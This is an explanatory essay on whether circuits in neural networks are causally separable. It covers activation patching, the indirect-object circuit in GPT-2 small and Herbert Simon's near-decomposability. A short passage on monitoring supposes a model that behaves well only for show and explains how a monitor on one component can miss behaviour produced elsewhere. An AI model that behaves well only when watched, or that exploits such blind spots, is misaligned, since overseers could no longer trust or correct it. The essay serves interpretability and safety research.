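# Can the circuits learned by a neural network be treated as causally separate parts?

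## What does it mean for parts of a network to be causally separable?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains the behaviour of trained neural networks in terms of their internal parts. Engineers write the training procedure, but training sets the weights, which number in the billions in large networks, and nobody specifies what any part should do. Researchers therefore start with the trained network, pick one behaviour and look for the parts that produce it. They call the parts they find, together with their connections, a circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) dates this programme to 2020 and describes its later spread to language models.

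Much of the evidence for circuits comes from experiments in which a researcher changes one part of a running network and records what happens to the output. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare this to knocking out a gene or blocking a receptor, where the experimenter alters one piece of a mechanism at a time to learn what each contributes. The inference is straightforward only when one part's contribution does not depend on what the other parts are doing at the time. Parts that meet this condition, exactly or nearly, are causally separable.

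### A transformer as a causal model

Most work on circuits in language models concerns transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that interpretability researchers still use in experiments, has 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which move information between token positions, and one multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Attention heads, MLP blocks, and the individual neurons inside MLP blocks are all components, meaning parts that an experimenter can change individually.

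A component does not send its output to a chosen neighbour. It adds the output to a running sum, the residual stream, from which every later component reads. Write *x* for the stream as it enters a layer, *h*₁ to *h*₁₂ for the heads of that layer, and *m* for its MLP block. The layer then computes

*x*′ = *x* + *h*₁(*x*) + *h*₂(*x*) + … + *h*₁₂(*x*)

*x*″ = *x*′ + *m*(*x*′)

and *x*″ enters the next layer. After the last layer a normalisation step rescales the stream, and a final matrix turns it into logits, one score for each possible next token. A standard function then converts the logits into probabilities.

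Equations of this kind make up a causal model in the technical sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes a structural equation model as a set of variables and equations that state how each variable depends on its immediate causes. Once the outside inputs are set, the equations determine the other variables. In a transformer, the variables are the component outputs, the outside input is the prompt, and nothing is random until the model samples a token. For this reason, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, call neural networks completely closed and controlled systems. Interpretability researchers can record and overwrite every number in the network, so they don't have to worry about unmeasured causes as epidemiologists do. For Geiger and colleagues, the hard part is finding a simpler causal description that fits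 the network, in which a whole group of neurons may represent a single variable.

It is hard to tell from the equations alone which components affect which. Heads in the same layer cannot affect one another, because they all read the same *x*. But a head in the sixth layer reads a sum that includes the outputs of 65 earlier components (twelve heads and one MLP block in each of five layers), and only the trained weights determine which of the 65 affect it.

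### Overwriting one part at a time

Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a fixed value and leaving all the other equations unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a gas grill, where the flame equals the gas level times the state of the igniter (1 if pressed, 0 if not), and how the meat cooks depends on the flame. An intervention sets the flame to low regardless of the gas level and the igniter. The meat comes out rare, but the gas level stays the same because an intervention affects only variables that depend on the one being set. In a transformer, the same operation overwrites an attention head's output during a run and lets the rest of the network compute as usual.

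Philosophers require an intervention to be "surgical". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that the intervention must change the outcome only through the altered variable. A drug trial without a placebo group doesn't meet this requirement, since being given a pill may help the patient even if the drug does nothing. Overwriting an attention head does meet it, because the new value can affect the output only through what the head adds to the residual stream.

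The remaining question is which value to write in. The field's standard example sentence helps explain the choice: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, named this task indirect object identification (IOI) and generated sentences for it from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

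An ablation is an intervention that removes a component's information, and three versions are common. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the output's usual average as a constant offset. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of prompts, which removes only the information that varies across the set. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over IOI sentences would still contain the information that a name was repeated. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, and only within the same template, to preserve the grammatical information. Resample ablation replaces the output with its value on one other prompt.

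Resample ablation is a form of activation patching, which copies a component's value from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give an example in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the output of one component, such as an MLP block. She then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replaces that block's output with the saved value, and measures how much the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" change. She repeats this for every other component of interest. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, the experiment finds components that process the landmark and misses those that behave the same on both prompts, such as any that represent only that the answer is a place. Patching from an Italian translation of the Colosseum prompt would instead find components that represent the language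 of the text.

The prompt on which the model shows the behaviour is called clean, and the other is called corrupted. Noising puts a component's value from the corrupted run into the clean run to see what breaks, which tests whether the component is necessary. Denoising puts the clean value into the corrupted run to see what recovers, which tests whether the component is sufficient. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) describes noising as the current default for measuring importance. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two methods are not symmetric.

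Both need a number for the output, usually the logit difference, which is the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one (here, "Mary" minus "John"). Over 100,000 IOI sentences, Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small, and the right name scored higher 99.3 percent of the time. At a difference of 3.56, the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John" (*e* to the power 3.56). But the logit difference compares only the two names, so a high value does not mean that the model completes such sentences reliably. The right name received an average probability of 49 percent, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a study of the same model on the same task, reports an accuracy of 79.7 percent.

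### Two senses of independence

The word "modular" turns up in this literature with two meanings, which are easy to run together.

In the theory of causation that Judea Pearl and James Woodward developed, modularity is a property of the equations. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) defines a variable as modular when one can intervene on it independently of intervening on the others. *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) quotes Woodward's version, that distinct mechanisms "should be changeable (in principle) independently of one another". The 2025 paper uses colour as an example of where this fails. Painting a scarlet ball blue changes both its colour and its exact shade, so "red" and "scarlet" cannot both be variables in one modular model. Treating a group of attention heads and one head in that group as separate variables would be the same mistake.

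A transformer divided into sensible components is modular by construction, because software can overwrite one head's output while leaving the weights of every other component, and hence its equation, unchanged. This satisfies the assumption that structural causal models make about interventions, which can't be taken for granted in other systems. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, note that these models are powerful tools when the world conforms to their assumptions, but argue that many of those assumptions suit everyday human surroundings badly.

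Modularity means that changing one component leaves the equations of the others intact, though their values can still change. If a researcher overwrites a head in an early layer, later heads receive different inputs and may well produce different outputs using the same equations. Modularity also doesn't determine how large the effect of the overwriting will be, or whether it will be the same next time.

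Write *Y*(*a*, *b*) for the network's output when the experimenter sets component A to *a* and component B to *b* and lets everything else compute as usual. A and B are separable if changing *a* changes *Y* by the same amount whatever *b* is. This happens exactly when *Y* is a sum of two terms, one that depends only on *a* and one that depends only on *b*. The gas grill is modular but fails this test, because turning the knob from low to high raises the flame by two steps if someone has pressed the igniter and has no effect otherwise.

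Separability is a matter of degree, since a component's effect may depend only slightly on the other components. It also depends on how the output is measured, so two heads can be separable in logits but not in probabilities. Suppose each head adds 1 to the logit difference between the right answer and the only alternative. The right answer then has a probability of 0.88 with both heads working, 0.73 with one and 0.50 with neither. Removing a head always lowers the logit difference by 1, but it lowers the probability by 0.15 if the other head is still working and by 0.23 if it isn't.

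One argument for measuring effects with the logit difference is that components' direct contributions to it add up if the normalisation step is held fixed, because the final matrix of a transformer is linear. But much of a component's influence passes through later heads and MLP blocks, which are not linear, so the architecture does not guarantee that these indirect effects add up. Experiments are needed to determine how far the effects in a trained network stay separable.

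### Two heads and three ways to combine them

A network with two heads shows what goes wrong when parts are not causally separable. Suppose heads A and B each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 when ablated, and the network outputs their sum, the larger of the two, or their product.

| Output | Both heads working | Cost of removing A alone | Cost of removing B alone | Cost of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
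| A + B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| max(A, B) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A × B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the sum, the drops in output from removing each head alone add up to the drop from removing both, so a researcher who tests heads one by one gets the right answer. For the maximum, the separate drops add up to 0, but removing both heads lowers the output by 1, because either head alone is enough to maintain it. The researcher would discard both and then find that the network needs at least one of them. For the product, the separate drops add up to 2, twice the drop from removing both, because the effect depends on both heads and is counted once for each. More prompts or more careful measurement would not fix either error. In all three networks, removing head A leaves head B's value and equation unchanged, so modularity holds.

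Heimersheim and Nanda discuss the same structures as logic gates, with the maximum as OR and the product as AND. They show that noising misses a head's effect in an OR gate, while denoising misses it in an AND gate. If both heads start at 1, removing A (noising) changes the sum by 1, the maximum by 0 and the product by 1. If both start at 0, restoring A (denoising) changes the sum by 1, the maximum by 1 and the product by 0, so the two procedures agree only for the sum.

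Something like the maximum occurs in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues ablated the MLP blocks one at a time, the model still did the IOI task well, except when they ablated the first block. When they ablated all the later blocks together, the model could no longer do the task. This suggests that the later blocks can compensate for one another but does not establish it, since eleven small losses might simply add up to a large one.

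### The circuit for indirect objects

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for this task contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. Together they carry out a procedure that a person could follow: find the names in the sentence, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. A head "attends" to a token when that token has a large weight in determining what the head copies. The groups of heads divide the work roughly as follows.

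- Previous token heads copy information about the first "John" to the position just after it.
- Induction heads, working at the second "John", use that copied information to locate the first.
- Duplicate token heads do a similar job more directly: they attend from the second "John" to the first and write down where it was.
- S-inhibition heads (four of them; S stands for the subject, John) carry this information to the end of the sentence and reduce the attention that the name movers give to "John".
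- Name mover heads (three) attend to the name that is left and copy it to the output.
- Negative name mover heads (two) also attend to that name but lower its score.
- Backup name mover heads (eight) mostly take on the copying when an experimenter ablates the regular name movers.

The first three groups contain nine heads in total. Wang and colleagues tested the proposed roles separately from the ablations. To test the name movers, they gave the head the vector of a name, as if it had attended only to that name, and checked whether the name was among the five highest-scoring outputs. It was in over 95 percent of cases, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

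Both awkward patterns from the two-head example probably appear in this list. The name movers pick the right name because the S-inhibition heads reduce their attention to the wrong one. This serial dependence fits the AND pattern. When Wang and colleagues patched the S-inhibition heads, the name movers shifted their attention towards the first "John", although their own weights hadn't changed. A backup head that takes over from a name mover fits the OR pattern.

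Wang and colleagues first tested the circuit by mean-ablating the attention heads outside it. The logit difference stayed within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87 percent of the performance. They left the MLP blocks intact, so the circuit's 26 heads did not produce this result alone.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues ran 1,000 IOI prompts through GPT-2 small and replaced head outputs with the values from matching sentences that had three unrelated names. Replacing the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and replacing the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. If the two groups were separable, replacing all 144 heads would lower it by the sum, 6.19. Instead it fell by 3.68, less than when only the circuit heads were replaced. So on this task, with this way of corrupting the prompt, the best-studied circuit in a language model is far from separable from the other heads.

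It is less clear how far that applies to other models. GPT-2 small is orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models, as Wang and colleagues acknowledged in 2022. But Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the IOI circuit the closest thing to a known right answer in a realistic language model, and the most common benchmark for methods that locate behaviours. Many claims about circuits therefore depend on it.

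### Explaining, editing and monitoring

Separability matters most immediately because it determines how many measurements an explanation requires. If 26 attention heads are separable, 26 measurements are enough to describe what any combination of them will do. If they are not, each head's role depends on which other heads are on, and there are 2²⁶ ways, about 67 million, of switching the heads on and off. "These three heads copy the name" then describes the network in only one state, and the claim has to be tested in other states to find out where else it holds.

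The same problem affects practical uses of interpretability. Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer, and the applications they examine include editing the knowledge stored in a model, steering its behaviour by changing its internal activations, and monitoring those activations. An engineer who edits a component to remove a piece of knowledge has tested the edit on certain prompts, with the other components in the states those prompts produce. If the edit's effect depends on those states, it may be larger or smaller on other prompts. The knowledge may also survive the edit if a second component can supply the same information.

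Monitoring appeals to safety researchers because tests of outward behaviour can miss a model that behaves well only for show. A monitor on one component relies on a steady relation between that component and the behaviour. In the max(A, B) network, a monitor on head A would detect nothing on a prompt where B alone produced the output. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

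## What is near-decomposability?

Hardly any system divides into parts that have no influence on one another, yet scientists routinely study one part and leave out the rest. Herbert Simon, then a professor of administration at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, worked out a class of cases in which they can do so safely. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, called a system nearly decomposable when its subsystems interact weakly but not negligibly. Such a system meets two conditions:

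1. In the short run, each subsystem behaves approximately independently of the short-run behaviour of the others.
2. In the long run, each subsystem depends on the others only in an aggregate way. It responds to a total or an average over another subsystem, and the detail behind that total makes no difference.

Simon illustrates near-decomposability with an office building whose outside walls insulate perfectly. The walls between rooms insulate well but let some heat through, and the partitions that divide each room into cubicles barely insulate. At the start, the temperature varies widely from cubicle to cubicle. After several hours, the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, though the rooms may still differ a lot. After several days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature.

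### Two rooms with numbers

A building with two rooms of two cubicles each is small enough to calculate by hand. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the temperatures in the first room, and *x*₃ and *x*₄ those in the second. Heat flows between two cubicles in proportion to their difference in temperature. The constant of proportionality, or coupling, is 1 for cubicles in the same room and 0.01 for every pair of cubicles in different rooms. The first cubicle then follows

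d*x*₁/d*t* = (*x*₂ − *x*₁) + 0.01(*x*₃ − *x*₁) + 0.01(*x*₄ − *x*₁)

and the other three follow equations of the same form. Subtracting the equation for *x*₂ from this one gives d(*x*₁ − *x*₂)/d*t* = −2.02(*x*₁ − *x*₂), so a difference inside a room decays at rate 2.02 and halves every 0.34 units of time. Averaging the equations over each room shows that the difference between the room averages decays at rate 0.04. It takes about 17 units to halve, fifty times as long.

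Now start every cubicle at 0 and add 10 degrees to the first. The second room's average follows 2.5(1 − *e*^(−0.04*t*)), and the temperatures develop like this:

| Time | Heated cubicle | Its neighbour | Each cubicle in the other room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 6.77 | 3.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 4.90 | 4.72 | 0.19 |
| 25 | 3.42 | 3.42 | 1.58 |
| 100 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 2.45 |

A calculation that leaves out the second room is wrong about the first by only 0.2 degrees at time 2. At time 100 it gives 5 degrees for the first room, nearly twice the true value. The walls are the same throughout, but the rooms can be treated as separate only over the shorter time.

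The second condition can be seen by changing where the heat starts. Adding 5 degrees to each cubicle of the first room, or adding 20 to one and taking 10 from the other, produces exactly the same curve in the second room, because only the total heat added enters the equation for its average. The match is exact because all the couplings between the rooms are equal. If the rooms instead touched only through *x*₂ and *x*₃, with a coupling of 0.04, heat added to the first cubicle would have to pass through its neighbour, and the second room would be about 0.05 degrees cooler than if the heat had started evenly spread. This difference would develop within the first few units of time and then fade.

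Independence in Simon's sense and causal separability do not imply each other. The heat equations are linear, so the effects of warming two cubicles always add up, at time 100 as well as at time 2, even though how much one room affects the other changes over time. Conversely, the knob and the igniter of the gas grill do not influence each other, yet they are not separable.

### The Simon-Ando result

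The general mathematics comes from *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (Ando and Simon, 1961). The paper represents a nearly decomposable system as a set of independent subsystems plus an aggregate system with one variable for each subsystem. The independent subsystems describe the system's short-run behavior, and the aggregate system describes its long-run behavior.

Iwasaki and Bhandari, in *Formal Basis for Commonsense Abstraction of Dynamic Systems*, restate the result in terms of the matrix of couplings. For the two rooms, the rate of change of each temperature is one row of this matrix multiplied by the four temperatures:

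```
-1.02    1.00    0.01    0.01
 1.00   -1.02    0.01    0.01
 0.01    0.01   -1.02    1.00
 0.01    0.01    1.00   -1.02
```

The large entries form two square blocks along the diagonal, one per room. In general, the matrix has the form *M* = *M*\* + ε*C*, where *M*\* contains only the blocks, ε is a small number and *C* contains the pattern of weak links. The solution is a sum of terms that each fade at their own rate. In the building, the rates are 2.02 for the temperature difference inside each room, 0.04 for the difference between the rooms, and 0 for the average temperature of the whole building, which never changes because no heat escapes.

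Because the rates differ greatly, the system passes through four stages. First, the cubicles in each room move towards a common temperature, and second, they reach it. Third, the temperatures of the rooms converge, while the cubicles within each room stay as warm as one another. Fourth, the whole building reaches one temperature. Simon pointed out that from the second stage on, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the dynamics of the entire building.

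The aggregate variable can combine unequal parts. Iwasaki and Bhandari give an example with two predator-prey pairs, in which each predator feeds mainly on the prey in its own pair. Once the fast changes have died out, the predator stays at 32 percent of the first pair's total population, so both populations can be calculated from that total alone.

*Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem* (Hartfiel, 1996) describes the same pattern for matrices of probabilities. Such a matrix could describe a person who wanders at random between cubicles and seldom leaves a room. After a few steps, her position within the room no longer depends on which cubicle she started in. Much later, her position no longer depends on which room she started in either.

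Representing each subsystem with one variable requires more than weak links between subsystems. Iwasaki and Bhandari add that the slowest process in each subsystem must also be slower than all the remaining processes in every subsystem. If thick partitions cut the coupling inside the second room to 0.01, the temperatures of its two cubicles would even out at a rate of 0.04, no faster than those of the rooms, so one thermometer could not represent both cubicles.

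Simon held that nearly decomposable systems are common in nature, although they make up a vanishingly small share of all conceivable systems. He thought that systems in which every variable is linked about equally strongly to almost all the others are much rarer in nature. In chemistry, the covalent bonds that hold a molecule together typically have energies of 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, compared with about 10 for the hydrogen bonds that can link one molecule to another. In an economy, the price of a commodity depends mainly on a few other commodities and on overall measures such as the average price level. Simon noted that consumption is an exception because it has strong links to most of the other subsystems, so the economy fits the definition only after some adjustment.

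Simon explained why such systems are common with a parable about two watchmakers, who each build watches from 1,000 parts. One builds stable subassemblies of ten, and the other has to start over whenever the telephone rings. Simon estimated that, with a one percent chance of interruption as each part is added, the second watchmaker needs about four thousand times as long per watch. Complex things that evolve from stable intermediate forms, and so have parts within parts, should therefore predominate. But Simon also considered that systems without this structure may largely escape human observation and understanding, in which case the examples scientists can list are a biased sample.

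### Causal ordering

Simon had earlier worked on how causation can have a direction when the equations of science do not. *Near-Decomposability and the Time-Scale Relativity of Causal Representations* (Weinberger, 2020) combines that work with Simon's work on near-decomposability.

The ideal gas law, *PV* = *kT*, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas but doesn't show which causes which. Simon inferred this from the order in which one can solve the whole set of equations describing the system. If the gas is in a rigid container inside a heat bath, the container fixes *V* and the bath fixes *T*. One must solve for these before solving for *P*, so temperature and volume cause pressure. Weinberger's *Intervening and Letting Go* contrasts this with a container that has a movable piston, where the weight on the piston fixes *P* instead of *V*, so temperature and pressure cause volume.

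*T* is exogenous, meaning that its value does not depend on the other variables in the model. Simon's method requires some prior causal knowledge, because calling a variable exogenous is already a causal claim. It also assumes that the equations are modular in Pearl and Woodward's sense.

Iwasaki and Simon extended the method in 1994 to systems that have not yet settled down. Their example is a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. Mooij (2026), in *Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*, writes out the equations, with *I* for the inflow, *O* for the outflow, *D* for the depth of the water, *P* for the pressure at the drain, *K* for the size of the drain and *g* for gravity:

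*O* = *I* (only once the water level has stopped changing)

*O* = *K*√*P*

*P* = *gD*

The inflow, the drain and gravity are exogenous. Solving in order gives *O* = *I*, then *P* = *I*²/*K*², then *D* = *I*²/(*gK*²). In this ordering the inflow determines the outflow, the outflow and the drain determine the pressure, and the pressure determines the depth. This is correct for the settled tub, even though one would expect depth to cause pressure and pressure to cause outflow. In the long run, the size of the drain affects the depth but not the outflow. If someone doubles the size of the drain, the outflow doubles at first and the water level falls until the depth is a quarter of what it was. By then the outflow has returned to its original rate.

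To represent the tub while the water level is still changing, Iwasaki and Simon replaced *O* = *I* with an equation in which the depth changes at a rate that depends on *I* and *O*. The causal ordering is then the expected one, in which the tub's history determines the present depth, depth determines pressure, and pressure and the drain together determine outflow. The inflow affects pressure and outflow only gradually, by changing the depth.

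Weinberger observes that this model treats the bathtub as nearly decomposable. Depth, pressure, drain and outflow form one subsystem, whose variables adjust to each other so fast that the adjustment can be treated as instantaneous. The inflow belongs to another subsystem and affects the tub slowly, and only through the difference between inflow and outflow.

### Changing the time scale of a model

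Iwasaki and Simon defined two operations that turn a causal model for one time scale into a model for another. One of them, equilibration, lengthens the time scale. The modeller picks a variable that is still changing, sets its rate of change to zero, deletes the equations that carried its value from one moment to the next, and reworks the causal ordering. Equilibrating the depth of the bathwater restores *O* = *I* and with it the backwards-looking model of the settled tub.

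Exogenization adapts a model to a shorter time scale by dropping influences that are negligible over that period and treating very slow variables as constants. For the first few seconds after someone enlarges the drain, the depth hardly changes, so a model of those seconds can treat it as fixed and leave out the inflow. In the building, exogenizing the second room's temperature leaves a model of heat moving between two cubicles. A model with one temperature per room results from equilibrating the temperature difference between the cubicles.

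Weinberger uses an example from a 1966 paper by Simon and Nicholas Rescher, in which a wheat harvest depends on rainfall and on the acres planted. Rainfall seems clearly exogenous, because growing wheat doesn't make it rain. Over a century, however, agriculture influences the climate. A model that covers a few years can ignore this influence, but a model that covers a century would need an arrow from wheat back to rainfall. The short-term model contains no reference to time, but it is accurate only for short periods.

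Weinberger concludes from this that causal representations are relative to a time scale. On Simon's account, a causal ordering depends on assumptions about which variables are exogenous and which groups of variables are independent. In a nearly decomposable system, those assumptions hold over some periods and fail over others, so the causal claims that depend on them are also valid only over some periods. Two claims that seem contradictory may therefore be compatible because they apply to different periods. For example, in a room with a thermostat, turning on an oven may raise the temperature five minutes later but not an hour later.

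Weinberger argues that adding detail to a causal model does not make it correct on every time scale, because every causal model relies on exogeneity and independence. The building example supports this. Its four equations seem to hold on every time scale, since they give the right temperatures at both time 2 and time 100, but they assume that the outside walls let no heat through, which is not true of any real wall over a long enough period.

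### Holding a variable and letting it go

Dash (2003), in *Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models*, also objected to such reasoning because intervening on a model after equilibrating it does not always give the same result as intervening first. For example, if an experimenter clamps the piston above the gas and then raises the absolute temperature by 20 percent, the pressure rises by 20 percent. In the equilibrium model, however, the weight on the piston fixes the pressure. Overwriting that model's equation for volume to represent the clamp leaves the pressure fixed, so the model predicts no change.

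Weinberger replies that the free piston and the clamped piston are two different systems, each with its own correct model. The free-piston model fails to predict what happens when someone clamps the piston, and the clamped-piston model fails to predict what happens when someone releases it, so he sees no reason to call only the first failure a defect. On this view, equilibrium models correctly describe settled systems, but Dash's practical point still holds. An experimenter who knows only how a system behaves when left to settle may be unable to predict what it will do when she holds one of its variables in place.

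Mooij shows that even the instruction "set the depth" is ambiguous for the settled bathtub. One way to set the depth is to seal the tub at a chosen height and keep it completely full, so that the outflow still equals the inflow. Another is to cut the sides down to the same height and let the water spill over, so that the flow through the drain is *K*√(*gD*) regardless of the inflow. The flow through the drain generally differs between the two cases even though the depth is the same, so an intervention has to specify which mechanism it replaces as well as which value it sets.

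### Systems that may not decompose

A mechanistic explanation accounts for what a system does by describing what its parts do and how they interact. Some philosophers doubt that highly interdependent systems can be explained this way. They argue that if every variable depends heavily on the others, the system cannot be divided into parts with behaviour of their own, so there are no parts for a mechanistic explanation to describe. Weinberger names two papers as examples of this debate. In *After the Philosophy of Mind*, Chemero and Silberstein (2008) discuss whether the cognitive and neural sciences should use mechanistic or dynamical explanations. In *Network representation and complex systems*, Rathkopf (2015) argues that when a system cannot be divided into parts, network science can explain its behaviour by the pattern of its connections.

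Rathkopf's leading example is a model of epidemics that Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz published in 1998. It starts with people in a ring, each in contact with a few nearest neighbours, and then redirects some contacts to people chosen at random. Redirecting a very small fraction sharply shortens the typical chain of contacts between two people but leaves the population almost as cliquish as before. Diseases that would otherwise have stayed within cliques can then spread widely. The explanation relies on a statistical property of the whole network, not on the role of any person or clique.

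Weinberger accepts that causal explanation and decomposition go together, since one must decompose even the bathtub to represent its causal relations away from equilibrium. But he points out that the same variables can be highly interdependent in the long run and nearly independent over shorter periods. The two-room building is an example. An observer who warmed one cubicle at a time and took readings only at time 100 would find that heat added anywhere warms every cubicle by about 2.5 degrees. She might conclude that the building has no parts, though she could have distinguished the two rooms by taking readings at time 2.

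So interdependence on one time scale does not prove that a system cannot be decomposed. Weinberger does not claim to have settled the debate, and his argument does not guarantee that every system separates on some time scale. If all the couplings in the building were 1, every temperature difference would decay at rate 4, and no time scale would reveal two rooms. Epidemics raise a further difficulty because Iwasaki and Bhandari assume a stable system, in which disturbances die away, whereas an infection can multiply after it arrives. A single carrier who crosses between two cliques can start an outbreak as large as the first, so a weak link may delay the effect without making it small.

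## Does near-decomposability apply to a neural network, and on what time scale?

Simon's two conditions are that parts behave nearly independently in the short run and that, in the long run, each depends on the others only in aggregate. Both refer to time, but a transformer's equations have no time variable, so applying the conditions requires a substitute for time. The candidates are the layers a signal passes through, the successive inputs or tokens the network processes, and the weight updates during training.

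Even in a system that fits Simon's definition, decomposability and aggregability hold over different periods. *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes* calls a system decomposable while its subsystems can be treated separately, and aggregable while one variable can represent each subsystem. At time 0.5, the two-room building is decomposable but not aggregable, because the cubicles in the heated room still differ by several degrees. At time 2 it is roughly both. At time 25 it is aggregable but not decomposable, because one thermometer per room is enough but each room now depends heavily on the other. Researchers could both study a circuit alone and summarise it in a sentence only during the middle period.

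Ando and Simon's theorem covers linear systems, which transformers are not. Bousquet and Slotine (2015) prove a nonlinear version in *A contraction based, singular perturbation approach to near-decomposability in complex systems*. It requires each subsystem to be contracting, meaning that any two starting states converge exponentially, and the coupling between subsystems to stay below a critical value. The full system then stays close to the combined behavior of its parts, with an error of the order of the coupling. Their example is a two-floor building where an air conditioner's thermostats have been swapped, so that it drives the temperatures of two rooms apart. At half the critical coupling, the building behaves as the theory predicts. At 2.5 times the critical value it has several resting states, and at five times it is often unstable.

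Bousquet and Slotine add that weak coupling does not guarantee Simon's second condition, that the parts of a subsystem influence other subsystems only as a group. That condition also requires the coupling to pass through a few combinations of variables. No one appears to have published a proof of a Simon-Ando result for transformers, so the case for applying near-decomposability to them rests on experiments and analogy.

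### Layers as time

Each layer of a transformer adds something to the residual stream, so a forward pass looks like a system that advances one step per layer. But the weights differ from layer to layer, whereas the walls of the building stay the same over time. The pass also ends after a fixed number of layers, 12 in GPT-2 small, whether or not the residual stream has settled. The theorem does not carry over directly because the forward pass has no equilibrium to approach.

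The idea that weak coupling accumulates does carry over to neural networks. Suppose the stream contains two quantities, *a* and *b*, and each layer adds one percent of *a* to *b* and one percent of *b* to *a*. If *a* starts at 1 and *b* at 0, then after 12 layers *a* is 1.01 and *b* is 0.12. After 100 layers *a* is 1.54 and *b* is 1.17. Ignoring the link is a tolerable approximation over 12 layers but a bad one over 100, even though the link is equally weak in every layer.

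This arithmetic applies to links between circuits. We expect stronger links inside a circuit, like those between cubicles in the same room. In GPT-2 small, for example, the S-inhibition heads strongly affect the name movers within a few layers.

Some image models come closer to settling. In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) studied vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. The token vectors kept growing in length with depth, so they did not converge in the ordinary sense. But their directions changed less and less in the late layers, and after a small perturbation the average path bent back towards the original one. Late updates were also confined to roughly six effective dimensions. This is reminiscent of influence through a few aggregates, though the experiment did not test whether those dimensions summarise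 particular groups of components.

Jacobs and colleagues also tested how much the rule changes from layer to layer. They trained a substitute for DINOv2, a widely used image model, that applies a few blocks of weights repeatedly in place of the original layers. The substitute reached 81.2 percent accuracy on ImageNet classification with two blocks and 83.0 percent with three, compared with 84.5 percent for the original. Swapping layers within a block of the original model preserved its accuracy, but swapping them between blocks destroyed it.

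So the computation falls into a few stages, each with nearly constant rules. The rules are not exactly constant because each block also received a learned signal identifying the layer it was imitating. Each stage is a run of consecutive layers, so finding stages does not show that two heads in the same stage work independently. The experiments did not include language models.

Looped transformers run the same layers several times. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports ablations in two such language models. In Ouro, removing the direction that represents one concept during the second loop alone changed none of the answers that had been correct, because later loops rebuilt the missing content. Removing ten directions did change answers. In Huginn, ablating only the last stretch of loops left 17 of 28 answers correct, the same number as ablating in every stretch. An intervention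 sustained across loops therefore tests something different from one applied briefly.

### Inputs and tokens as time

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence by applying the same weights at every step to its current state and the next input. It can settle into a stable state, so Simon's terms fit it better than they fit one pass through a transformer. Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues identified two mechanisms for short-term memory and checked their findings across 35,000 recurrent networks. One mechanism uses regions where the state hardly moves, which could serve as a slow variable. The other uses limit cycles, in which the state keeps moving around a closed loop, so a network can also hold information without settling.

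The couplings in a recurrent network also change as it runs, whereas a single matrix describes the building's couplings at every moment. For a nonlinear network, the corresponding matrix is the Jacobian, which gives the effect of a small change in each neuron on every neuron one step later. Its entries depend on the network's current state, so two neurons may be almost independent at one step and strongly linked at the next.

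*MechInterp for Recurrent Computation*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), presents a method for finding circuits under these conditions. The method ablates neurons for a limited window of steps to find when each one matters, and calculates Jacobians along the network's path to find which connections are effective at that time. On synthetic tasks with known mechanisms, it recovered the right circuits with high precision and was more robust than selecting neurons by correlation.

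The same paper applies the method to anatomically constrained networks trained on recordings from the Allen Institute's Visual Behavior dataset. VIP cells, a class of inhibitory neuron, contributed to processing unexpected stimuli. Some causal contributions were specific to certain times, and analyses that ignore time missed them.

A related NeurIPS 2025 paper, *Time-Resolved Circuit Discovery in RNNs via Windowed Causal Interventions and Local Linearization*, reports a result closer to what Simon described. Its networks had to store a value and respond to signals according to context. When the context switched, the circuit that held the memory stayed stable while a separate gating circuit reconfigured. This is experimental evidence that parts of small networks can change on different schedules, but it does not show that the memory circuit depends on the gating circuit only through its aggregate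 behavior.

Text generation also has a fast and a slow part. For each new token, a transformer computes fresh activations in every layer and stores some of the resulting vectors for use in processing later tokens. Adding the 501st token leaves the stored vectors of the first 500 unchanged. Weinberger distinguishes variables that depend only on the present values of their causes from variables with a "memory", which also depend on their own past. The activations for one token depend only on present values once the token and the stored vectors are given, while the store itself has a memory. Researchers can therefore treat the store as constant while studying a single token.

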